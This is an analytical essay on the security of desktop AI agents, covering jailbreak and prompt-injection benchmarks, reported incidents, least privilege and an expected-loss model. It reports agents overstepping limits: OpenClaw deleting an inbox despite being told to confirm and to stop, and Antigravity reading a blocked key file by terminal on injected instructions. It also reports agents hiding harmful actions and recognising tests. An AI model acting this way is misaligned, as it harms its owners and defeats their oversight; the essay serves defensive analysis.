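If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, Astra would refuse all ten attempts on about 41% of requests, and all fifty on about 1%. But if 8.5% of requests always succeeded and the rest never did, it would still refuse 91.5% of them after fifty attempts. Real models lie between these extremes, and an attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than one who guesses blindly. The 91.5% figure therefore doesn't measure how well Astra resists repeated attempts. OpenAI's multi-turn tests do measure this, and Astra did better on them than earlier models.

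OpenAI's "agentic safe completion" tests use conversations modelled on real use and judge what the model does along the way as well as its final reply. Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at recognizing harmful requests, including requests to help with fraud or plan violence, and at avoiding harmful actions. OpenAI describes the test cases as deliberately hard, so the error rates do not measure how often ordinary users encounter failures.

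According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, and its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol had become easier to jailbreak, and adjusted the point at which they refuse high-risk requests. Mowshowitz describes this adjustment as only a partial remedy. Jailbreak resistance can evidently decline from one version to the next even when the developer is testing for it, so results for an older model are a poor guide to its successor.

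Test results for recent models are also harder to interpret, because these models more often raise the possibility that they are being tested. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 did so more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If a model refuses more often when a task looks like a test, its test results would overstate how often it refuses in real use.

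### Why refusals weaken

One possible reason agents refuse less often than chat models is that developers have mostly taught models to refuse in conversation. The training examples contain a harmful question and a polite refusal, whereas an agent sees a screenshot or terminal output and must produce the next command. The results from BrowserART and CUAHarm fit this explanation. In CUAHarm, models recognized the familiar chat topics in one half much more reliably than the harmful changes to a computer in the other. OpenAI's results suggest that further training helps. But Gemini 2.5 Pro refused more as an agent than in chat, so the setting does not affect every model the same way.

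Another explanation is that an agent carries out a harmful task in small steps, each of which may look innocent. The planner experiment by Ding and colleagues, described earlier, supports this explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 caused harm far more often when it received a list of steps instead of the original request. The explanation cannot account for most of the compliance in BrowserART or CUAHarm, where requests state the harmful task at the start. It applies better to long tasks and to users who deliberately split up a request.

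Agents may also comply because they believe a user who falsely claims to have permission, as described earlier. In August 2026, hackers used the agent in Cursor, a programming tool, to attack seven companies after persuading it that a break-in was only a simulation, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026).

A prompt can also imply permission. CUAHarm's system prompt gave the machine's password in the first person, so an agent could reasonably have assumed that the speaker owned the machine. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still responded to signs of bad intent in some requests, since it refused 16 of the original tasks and none of the harmless versions. It overlooked or accepted such signs in many other tasks.

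OpenAI and Anthropic now assess users partly outside the conversation. OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse more readily when the company has flagged the user as potentially high risk, and Anthropic gives Mythos only to organizations that it has vetted. These checks provide better evidence about a user than a typed claim that anyone could make. They work less well on a shared or unlocked computer, where the provider's assessment of the owner applies to anyone who uses it.

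The harness probably also contributes to the gap, because telling an agent to finish the job and return only commands pushes it toward compliance. Developers can change that instruction far more easily than they can retrain a model. Rerunning CUAHarm's common prompts with an agent prompt that explicitly allows refusal would show how much of the gap comes from the instruction.

For open, single requests like those in CUAHarm, chat-centred training and the ambiguity of the tasks seem the most likely causes of the low refusal rate on computer tasks. Pressure to comply cannot explain the low rate by itself, because that pressure was the same for the common prompts.

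### Can resistance to jailbreaks be complete?

The argument over complete resistance to jailbreaks became public with Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that a model this capable could cause serious damage in areas such as cybersecurity if it had no safeguards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that more than 1,000 hours of testing found no universal jailbreak, which is a reusable trick that works on most harmful requests in an area.

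The security technologist Bruce Schneier reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that within days someone had got around the guardrails meant to stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. This does not necessarily contradict Anthropic, because a trick that works on one request may fail on most others. But someone who wants one particular attack may need only one success, so the absence of a universal jailbreak is a much weaker guarantee than it sounds.

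That same month, the US government classified Fable as a dangerous munition and used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from the model, as Schneier describes in *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026). Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans, so it shut off access for everyone. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a later version for all users in November.

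The order and the reported bypass came close together, but that does not show that one caused the other. Schneier argued that the order would not help, because capabilities are rising across the whole field and restricting one model leaves the others available. He thought a real solution would require collective action that is not currently possible. He also called Anthropic's earlier announcement that Mythos was too dangerous for general release "obviously self-serving". The order restricted who could use Fable, whereas Anthropic's safeguards restrict what the model will do for anyone with access. A company that wants to make misuse rare and difficult may accept a safeguard that occasionally fails, but a government that regards a single serious attack as intolerable may not.

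The most encouraging evidence comes from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that tested four leading models in July 2026. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that researchers combined more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques into 1,500 attacks on each model, 1,000 of them random and 500 guided by experts. The harmful requests were for help with cybersecurity crimes or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the requests in one of these areas.

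FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but it found 448 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each one cost about $58 to find for Grok and $278 for Gemini, while the unsuccessful search of the other two models cost more than $14,200. FAR.AI concludes that existing engineering can prevent the weaknesses it found.

Zero successes in 1,500 attempts suggests that fewer than about 0.2% of similar attacks would work, but that limit doesn't apply to techniques nobody has published yet. These counts would also leave out an attack that worked on half of the requests. FAR.AI calls its standard "a floor, not a ceiling" and notes that an attacker refused by one model can switch to another.

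Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The tracker's results for Google's newest models, Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, look strong but concern prompt injection, so they do not show how often these models refuse harmful requests from their users.

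A model that refused everything would never carry out a harmful task, so developers have to decide how much legitimate work they will give up for safety. Anthropic tuned Fable 5's safeguards to be cautious and admitted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, although they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 overall and about 60% fewer for cybersecurity, and Anthropic said that the safeguards were just as robust. If so, most of the blocks it eliminated had been false alarms. But requests whose legitimacy depends on who is asking will always be hard to classify.

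Developers can make jailbreaks much rarer and more expensive, as the difference between costs of $58 and more than $14,200 shows, but nothing so far suggests that they can rule them out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company plans for this with several layers of protection, so that if one fails, another can prevent the harm, limit it or alert someone who can intervene. For an agent on a personal computer, those layers include limits on which files, programs and accounts it can use.

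## How often outsiders can redirect an agent through what it reads

An agent that sorts a user's email reads whatever the senders wrote. A sender can include instructions meant for the agent, which is called prompt injection. The best models of September 2026 followed such instructions in well under 1% of attempts when testers used a fixed set of known attacks. Attackers who could adapt to the model succeeded much more often in some settings.

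### Why a model can mistake text for orders

Conventional programs keep commands separate from data. If someone types "delete this file" into a spreadsheet cell, the program stores the words without acting on them, because its commands come from its own code and menus. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and everything the agent has read as one long sequence.

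Developers put markers into the model's input to show where a user's message begins or a tool's output ends. The markers help, but the model has learned only from examples how much weight to give them, and an outsider can write text that imitates them. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that this kind of imitation was among the most successful techniques against both Claude and GPT models.

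Screenshots make the problem harder because a screenshot is a single picture with no markers showing who wrote each part. It may show the accountant's own notes, a client's email, an advertisement and a warning from the operating system, and the model has to judge from the layout which is which. It also can't ignore all instructions on the screen, because it needs form labels and error messages to do its work.

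On an ordinary day, the accountant's agent might read emails, attachments, calendar invitations, comments in shared documents, search results and advertisements. Outsiders can write any of these without touching her laptop or knowing who she is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 notes that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarizes it.

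### Early demonstrations

In October 2024, within days of Anthropic's first preview of computer use, the security researcher Johann Rehberger set up a web page containing instructions to download and run a program. When he had Claude visit the page on a test machine, Claude downloaded the file, changed its settings so that it could run, and started it. The program connected to Rehberger's server, which gave him remote control of the machine. Anthropic had warned users about this risk when it released the preview. This single demonstration doesn't establish how often such attacks work.

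*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) measured how often hidden instructions on a website can redirect an agent. The tests connected a virtual machine running a desktop operating system to working copies of three web platforms, so that an agent could read the instructions on a website and then do harm on the computer itself. They covered 216 scenarios in four versions each, or 864 examples. In the main tests, the agent started at the page containing the hidden instructions, because an agent that failed to reach it would have looked safe.

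Claude 3.7 Sonnet carried out the attacker's task in 42.9% of the tests and OpenAI's Operator in 7.6%. Some agents often tried the attacker's task but failed to complete it. One tried in 92.5% of cases, far more often than any agent succeeded. When the agents had to find their own way to the injection, as they would in real use, Claude Opus 4 still completed the attacker's task in 48% of the tests. Operator's rate was lower partly because it often stopped to check with the user. The project's website, *RedTeamCUA* (2026), has recordings of Operator following injections with those checks switched off.

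### The Gray Swan competition

While Liao and colleagues wrote their attacks in advance, the testing company Gray Swan invited the public to invent attacks in late 2025, with $40,000 in prizes. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2% of the time.

Each scenario began partway through a harmless task, such as checking an inbox for urgent messages. The contestant wrote text for one fixed spot in the material the agent was about to read, trying to make the agent perform a particular harmful action. In the inbox scenario, the agent had to mark an email about an important contract deadline as read, so that the user would miss it. In most scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to conceal what had happened. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the reply.

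Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates understate how often the agents did harm, because they count only attacks that the agent also concealed. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed the harmful action about 16% of the time but concealed it in only about half of those cases. Opus 4.5 concealed about a quarter of its harmful actions. An owner who reads the agent's closing message therefore has some chance of noticing an attack, though perhaps too late to stop it.

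Contestants eventually succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37, even though the success rate per attempt was low. Successes against each model accumulated at a fairly steady pace as contestants kept trying.

Attacks succeeded most often against agents that called online services directly (4.82% of attempts), followed by agents using a graphical interface (3.13%) and coding agents (2.51%). Some models, however, were most vulnerable when using a graphical interface. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 16.2% of those attempts, and Opus 4.5 in 1.1%, about twice its overall rate. Only eight scenarios tested graphical interfaces, all on simple web pages built for the competition, so the results may not apply to a full desktop.

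More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between a model's score on a difficult science test and its vulnerability was weak (r = −0.31) and could easily have arisen by chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but contestants succeeded against Gemini nearly twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a developer's training methods matter more than general ability.

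Researchers also reran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, whereas none of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. An attacker who can hijack a strong model may therefore not need to know which agent the victim uses.

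### Repeated attempts

Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It also turns the contestants' best attacks into a fixed benchmark. The version Anthropic used for Fable 5.1 covers 37 scenarios and has 1,804 attacks, which were chosen because they worked on many models. The benchmark measures how likely an attacker is to succeed at least once within one, 10 or 15 attempts, averaged over the scenarios.

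The chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts follows from the formula used earlier for jailbreaks, where *p* is the chance of success in each attempt:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For *p* = 0.1%, this gives about 1.0% after 10 attempts and 1.5% after 15. The table compares Anthropic's measured results with what the formula predicts from each model's rate for a single attempt.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | Predicted for 10 | Predicted for 15 |
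|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 3.9% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

All the measured figures for repeated attempts are lower than predicted. As with repeated jailbreaks, this may be because successes cluster in a few vulnerable scenarios. For example, if one scenario in ten gave the attacker a 6% chance per attempt and the other nine gave none, the average success rate would be 0.6% for one attempt, 4.6% for ten and 6.0% for 15, which is close to the pattern for Fable 5.

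For Fable 5.1, rounding could explain the whole difference. Attacks succeeded in five of its 7,124 benchmark runs, or 0.07%, which would round up to 0.1% in the published table. At 0.07%, the formula gives 0.7% after ten attempts and just over 1.0% after 15, almost exactly the measured rates. Rounding cannot explain the gap for Fable 5, because even a true rate of 0.55% would predict 7.9% after 15 attempts.

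The breakdown by setting is better evidence that successful attacks on Fable 5.1 cluster. After 15 attempts, the attacker had succeeded in 4.1% of cases on graphical interfaces, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in direct tool use. The 4.1% figure, four times the overall rate, is the relevant one for people whose agent operates a desktop by clicking. All these figures rest on only five successes, so the exact ratio is unreliable.

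#### GPT-6 Astra and later models

OpenAI reports an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts for GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its version of the benchmark had 1,810 attacks from roughly the same competitions. Fable 5.1 appears considerably more resistant, but the two tests differed. OpenAI submitted a version of Astra with safeguards on, while Anthropic left out its injection-specific protections but kept the classifiers that can pass a request to an older model. Astra's result is close to the 9.2% that Anthropic lists for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant non-Claude model in its comparison. Most of the other non-Claude models fell between 24% and 53%.

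OpenAI also tested Astra against GPT-Red, an automated attacker it built. Indirect attacks succeeded 0.21% of the time against Astra, compared with 3.77% against Astra's predecessor. But OpenAI uses the same approach to train its models, so Astra may be better prepared for GPT-Red than for an unfamiliar attacker.

Another OpenAI test is closer to what an agent might come across by accident. The agent had to do a browsing task without an internet connection, but it could reach a simulated message board where earlier posts urged it to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed those instructions in 52% of runs. Astra used the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions.

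These results may not hold for the models' November replacements, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is less resistant to jailbreaks than its predecessor, and resistance to injection could also weaken from one version to the next.

### Why fixed attacks understate the danger

A benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, but a real attacker can change one that fails. Developers can also train their models on published attacks. Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier research in which attackers who changed their methods got past defences with a reported attack success rate of zero.

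Anthropic reports benchmark results only for models that contestants did not target in the competition that produced the benchmark, because targeted models tend to do worse against attacks tailored to them. This makes the comparison fairer, but it adds to the problem because nobody wrote any of the attacks with Fable 5.1 in mind.

Anthropic also ran a tougher test using Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which improves its attacks by learning from how models respond. Gray Swan trained Shade on the test scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. In 40 coding scenarios, the newest version succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts against Fable 5.1, and it succeeded at least once in 38 of the scenarios. On the fixed benchmark, the success rate for coding was 0.3% after 15 attempts.

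Almost all of this weakness came from a safeguard, the classifiers that passed about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests in the Shade test to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded nearly nine times in ten against Opus 4.8, but none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the attacks in the requests passed to Opus 4.8, because the classifiers may have diverted the most dangerous ones.

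Diverting requests to an older model can therefore make it harder for the user to misuse the agent but easier for an outsider to inject instructions. Fable 5.2 may have less of this problem because it blocks fewer cybersecurity requests. But Anthropic measured that reduction in early testing of its products, according to Help Net Security, and it could be smaller when the agent is under attack.

Shade did much worse on graphical interfaces. Against Fable 5.1, it succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts (0.07%), in two of 14 scenarios. Against Fable 5, it succeeded in 2.50% of attempts, but in only six scenarios. Had those successes been spread evenly, 200 attempts per scenario would have been enough to succeed in nearly all 14. All five successes against Opus 5 came in a single scenario. These results are stronger evidence of clustering than the benchmark provides, and they suggest that developers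 could remove much of the remaining risk by finding and fixing the few situations where attacks succeed.

In some of these tests, models were much harder to redirect when they could reason before acting. Shade's success rate against Opus 5 on graphical interfaces was 0.18% with reasoning and 3.57% without it. The original competition had reasoning switched off for most models, so its results may overstate how vulnerable they are in normal use.

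### Why a test may overstate the danger

Contestants could see the whole conversation before the injection and knew which action they had to trigger. Someone attacking an accountant's agent by email does not know what she will ask it to do or which programs it will have open. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to a single injected message, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. They did not test attacks spread over several messages, which might work better.

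Gray Swan also gave Shade an advantage by training it on the same scenarios it later attacked. Anthropic argues that real attackers cannot train this way because they do not know how the victim has set up the agent, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

Most of these tests also leave out protections that products have. Anthropic's products use probes, which check what the agent has read for signs of injected instructions before the model acts on it. In the coding test with the newest version of Shade, the probes cut the success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%, although Shade still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. On graphical interfaces, the probes made no difference to Fable 5.1, which had failed only twice without them.

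The results for browsers were better. Anthropic placed attacks written by professional testers in 110 browser environments and ran Claude in its Cowork software. Without safeguards, 2.64% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. None succeeded when Anthropic switched on "auto mode", which combines the probes with a second check on the agent's actions. However, this was again a fixed set of attacks. The testers had developed them against Opus 4.7 and had no chance to adapt them to auto mode.

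Gray Swan is running a three-week public contest in which participants attack agents in the software that customers use, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. The contest should give a better idea of what the protections add when attackers can respond to them.

Still, a limit on attempts against one victim protects people less than it seems to, because an attacker can buy the same agent the accountant uses, practise on it in private for as long as necessary, and send only the version that works. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had first worked on, at least half worked again. Some of those attacks would fail in real use, where tasks and settings differ, but the attacker can send one tested email to thousands of accountants, once each.

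## Why control of the whole desktop raises the stakes

Once a jailbreak or a malicious email has got past an agent's training, the damage depends on what the agent can do. An agent that can edit only one spreadsheet can ruin that spreadsheet, while one with full control of an accountant's laptop can send her clients' tax files to a stranger and delete the originals.

The argument that full access raises the stakes has four premises:

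1. The agent acts with all the rights of the account it runs under.
2. Those rights go far beyond what any single task needs.
3. Rights in different programs combine into harms that no single program allows.
4. Little stands between the model's choice of an action and its effect.

If these are true, then once the model's refusals fail, the account's reach sets the limit of the harm.

### Acting with the owner's rights

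Most programs on a personal computer have ambient authority, meaning they automatically hold all the rights of the account they run under, even those their task doesn't require. A calculator program on the accountant's laptop may well be able to open her tax files, but it never does because its code contains no instruction to do so. But an agent's next action depends on the text it reads, some of which an outsider may have written.

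By default, OpenClaw has the privileges of the account that installed it, according to IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), a guide from Singapore's technology and media regulator. Unless the user turns on sandboxing, it can open files anywhere on the computer, including its own stored keys and login tokens. An attacker who takes over the agent gets the same access.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, took 116 operating-system mechanisms from standard textbooks and looked for a counterpart to each in current coding agents. Eleven had a full equivalent and 65 had none. Most of the missing ones were protections, such as separate levels of privilege or a log that the program cannot alter. The title refers to Ring 0, the processor mode in which the core of an operating system runs without restrictions. That comparison is a little strong, since an agent on an ordinary account is still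 limited to what the account can do. Within the account, though, a stranger's text can lead to the same actions as the owner's request.

Checks built into an agent's individual tools do not solve this. Li and colleagues found that when the file-editing tool blocked a write to a file, the same write went through in the terminal. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes a similar case from November 2025 involving Antigravity, Google's programming tool. Antigravity blocked the model from opening a file of access keys, so the model, following instructions hidden on a web page, read the file with a terminal command.

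Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, found a related flaw in OpenClaw and three similar agents, two of them designed with security in mind. In all four, the code that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that handled incoming text. An attacker who takes over the text-handling code may therefore be able to interfere with the code that controls file access.

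### The confused deputy

The term "confused deputy", used earlier for an agent that obeys a guest at the keyboard, is much older than AI agents. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, let users name a file to receive its debugging notes. The compiler also kept usage statistics, so Tymshare had given it permission to write in the directory where they were stored, which also held the billing records. One user named the billing file for the notes, and the compiler overwrote it.

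The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's rights. Hardy blamed the problem on the compiler having authority from two sources, its user and the company, with no way to indicate which one it was using. He proposed capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The user would hand over a capability for the output file along with the request. A user with no capability for the billing records could not get the compiler to write to them.

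An agent that sorts the accountant's email is in much the same position as the compiler, because it acts with her rights while reading text from people who don't have them. Hardy's remedy is harder to apply to the agent. The compiler used separate code for debugging notes and statistics, so a programmer could attach the correct authority to each. A model doesn't have separate code for each task, so the harness cannot reliably trace a particular click to the accountant's request or to a stranger's email. Software outside the model can still withhold rights that a stranger might exploit.

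A hijacked program can also pass its permissions to another program. Krebs on Security (2026) describes an attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant, that began in January 2026. Cline's developers used an agent to sort problem reports from the public, and the attacker submitted a report whose title contained an instruction to install a package. After exploiting several more flaws, the attacker got a malicious package into an official update, which installed OpenClaw with full system access on thousands of machines whose owners had agreed only to run Cline.

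### More rights than any task needs

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out the standard rule against excess rights, called least privilege. Under this rule, every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (reproduced for a university security course in Levchenko, *Principles*, 2017). The rule is mainly meant to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to examine after someone has misused a right.

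A desktop agent usually breaks this rule by a wide margin. In *TClone*, Huang, Asch and colleagues (2026) measured the gap by having a person and an agent do the same application tasks from OSWorld, then counting the files and kinds of system call each task used. A system call is a program's request to the operating system, for example to open a file or start a network connection. The unrestricted machine offered more than 400 kinds of system call and over 100,000 files. For tasks such as browsing and coding, both the person and the agent used roughly a quarter of those kinds of call and orders of magnitude fewer files than were available.

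The file count is more useful for judging the danger than the number of kinds of system call, because an agent cannot leak a file it cannot open. A hundred kinds of system call are plenty for stealing data, since opening a file and sending it somewhere takes only a few, and ordinary office work needs the same ones. The measurements come from a test machine, and a larger share of the files on the accountant's laptop would probably hurt someone if they leaked. The tasks measured were also application tasks, which suit narrow limits. Huang and colleagues, who turn such recordings into a security profile for each application, treat installing software and configuring the system separately because those jobs need broad and irregular access.

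One reason people give agents too much access is that different tasks need different rights. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who wants a summary of the open issues in one project on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. The agent needs two read-only tools for that project, but one common type of access token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project the programmer can open. A narrower token would cover the summary, but the next task might be to repair the code, and the one after that might involve a different project. A fixed set of rights that covers all three tasks gives the agent more access than any one of them needs.

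Excess rights were common before agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, 99.8% of which had more rights than they needed. People have tolerated this because most of the excess rights sit unused, but agents seem more likely to use them. Parkinson and colleagues also cite a study that tested 11 agents in 544 scenarios. Six of the agents chose a more privileged tool in over 30% of cases, even though a less privileged one would have been enough.

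IMDA advises users to create several agents with narrow roles, such as one for the calendar and another for code, rather than a single "all-powerful" agent. To copy totals from a bank statement, the accountant's agent needs that statement, one workbook and the ability to send one email. Her user account also gives the agent access to several dozen other clients' files and her bank.

### Harms that need more than one program

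*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three abilities that together let an attacker use an agent to steal data: accessing private data, reading content that the attacker might have written, and sending information to the outside. Removing any one of these abilities prevents this kind of theft.

On the accountant's laptop, the tax folder holds private data, the browser can bring in an attacker's text, and the cloud backup can send files out. An email program combines all three, because it stores private messages, accepts mail from anyone and can send replies. Limiting an agent to email therefore leaves the trifecta in place.

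Willison thinks the ability to send data is usually the easiest of the three to remove. OpenAI took this approach with ChatGPT in June 2026, adding an optional Lockdown Mode that limits outgoing network requests. Removing this ability is much harder on a full desktop, where the browser, email program, cloud backup and terminal can all send data. Even loading an image can reveal information, because the web address the agent requests can contain stolen text.

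The trifecta describes only data theft by an outsider, and other attacks don't need all three of its conditions. Hidden instructions can make the agent delete a folder even if it has no way to send data out. A guest at the keyboard can jailbreak the agent by typing to it directly, without hiding instructions in something it reads.

Parkinson and colleagues point out that the trifecta depends on what an agent holds at the same time, so nobody can find it by looking at one action. This is a problem for systems that ask the owner to approve one program at a time. The agent can reach seven items on the accountant's laptop, which make 21 pairs and 35 groups of three. Most are harmless, but a request to use the email program doesn't show that she approved the tax folder ten minutes earlier.

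Closing the tax folder again would not fully solve this, because the folder's contents may remain in the model's record of the session. Parkinson and colleagues therefore propose rules that account for everything the agent has had access to since the session began. An action in one program can also trigger another program. Anthropic warns that if Claude clicks a link in an email program, the link may open in Chrome even if the user has never let Claude use Chrome. Anthropic can hide the Chrome window from Claude but cannot stop the link from opening.

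In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used simulated copies of more than 50 services to test attacks that involve several programs. In one attack, a calendar note tells the agent to work through a to-do list in a document the user trusts. One item on the list changes the user's emergency contact, and another pays a deposit to the emergency contact. Each item looks like a chore, but together they send the user's money to the attacker through PayPal.

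In DTap, attacks succeeded about a quarter of the time even against Claude Code, the most resistant of the agent products that Chen and colleagues compared. An automated attacker had refined these attacks, so ordinary ones would probably succeed less often. Agents were more cautious on PayPal and shopping sites than in email, messaging and calendars. An attacker might get around that caution by putting a payment request in the calendar, so that the payment looks like one of the user's own tasks.

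### From the model's decision to its effect

Saltzer and Schroeder also called for complete mediation, in which the system checks every access to every object. Many agents rely on the owner to do this checking by approving actions one at a time. However, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of permission requests and that a quarter of interactive sessions begin with the requests switched off.

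Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers to work with Claude Code and replaced one permission request in each session with one for an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had none of their own files at risk, and most requests in real use are harmless, so owners may approve dangerous commands at a different rate. But owners who have already approved fifty requests probably don't read the next one very carefully either.

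The same experiment provides the best evidence against the fourth premise. Auto mode, which replaces approval requests with an automatic check, blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most Claude Code plans in August 2026 and announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps in October.

Willison accepts that auto mode is safer than constant requests for approval, but he worries about the remaining 11%. He also doubts that any such check could catch an ordinary-looking command that fetches a malicious package. Li and colleagues found in tests that a model-based monitor of this general type received text that the agent controlled, so an attacker who has redirected the agent may also be able to influence the monitor.

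Instructions to the agent are a much weaker protection. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, told OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her inbox anyway. She messaged it from her phone to stop, but it kept going and she had to run to the computer, according to Krebs on Security. Nobody had attacked or jailbroken the agent. It had permission to delete email, and her instruction did not remove that permission.

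Owners can reverse some effects. Huang and colleagues designed TClone to run an agent in a copy of the owner's workspace, so the owner can discard the copy if the work goes wrong. But TClone can't recall an email or refund a payment. The fourth premise is therefore strongest for actions with effects outside the computer and for agents like OpenClaw on their default settings, and weaker for products that automatically check each action.

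### A simple model of expected loss

A short formula separates what refusal training does from what restriction does. Let *a* be the chance that someone tries to misuse the agent in a given year, and *s* the chance that the attempt succeeds. Let *R* be the set of assets the agent can reach. For each asset *i* in *R*, *dᵢ* is the chance that a successful attack damages it, and *cᵢ* is the cost if that happens. The expected loss per year, *L*, is

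*L* = *a* × *s* × Σ (*dᵢ* × *cᵢ*), summed over every *i* in *R*

Refusal training lowers *s*. Restriction removes assets from *R*, so the sum has fewer terms.

The table applies the formula to the accountant, assuming she has 40 clients. All the figures are invented. The last column shows what remains if the agent can use only the spreadsheet program and one client's folder.

| Asset | Chance of damage | Cost | Chance × cost, full desktop | Chance × cost, restricted |
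|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client tax files | 30% | $200,000 | $60,000 | $1,500 |
| Email account | 30% | $30,000 | $9,000 | $0 |
| Bank account | 10% | $50,000 | $5,000 | $0 |
| Cloud backup | 10% | $40,000 | $4,000 | $0 |
| Workbooks | 20% | $10,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Total | | $330,000 | $80,000 | $3,500 |

Suppose an attempt has a 50% chance of happening each year and a 2% chance of succeeding. With the full desktop, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.02 × $80,000, or $800 a year. The next table compares this with the expected losses for an agent that is one-twentieth as likely to be fooled and for the restricted agent.

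| Arrangement | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected loss per year | Average loss after a success | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full desktop | 2% | $800 | $80,000 | $330,000 |
| Full desktop, better refusals | 0.1% | $40 | $80,000 | $330,000 |
| Restricted | 2% | $35 | $3,500 | $15,000 |
| Restricted, better refusals | 0.1% | $1.75 | $3,500 | $15,000 |

Better refusals and restriction reduce the yearly average by similar amounts here only because of the numbers chosen. Better refusals make successful attacks rarer without changing the loss from each one, whereas restriction reduces the loss from each one. An accountant whose business would not survive a $330,000 loss has good reason to care about the last column even if the yearly average is small.

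The effect of restriction is also easier to predict. The accountant can list the files and programs her agent can open. Nobody can tell her the true value of *s*, because it depends on attacks that people haven't invented yet. Even the measured rate depends heavily on whether the attacker can adapt, as the tests of Claude Fable 5.1 showed.

In practice, the formula's terms affect each other, although it treats them as independent. Password-reset messages arrive in the accountant's email, so removing the agent's access to email also lowers the chance of damage to her other accounts. It also stops attacks from reaching the agent by email, which lowers *a*. Training can also work better for some assets than others, as it seems to have done for payments in DTap. A more exact version would give each asset its own chance of success, *sᵢ*, and make each *dᵢ* depend on everything else in *R*. It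 would also have to count the value of the work that a restricted agent can no longer do.

### Objections

#### A malicious owner already has these rights

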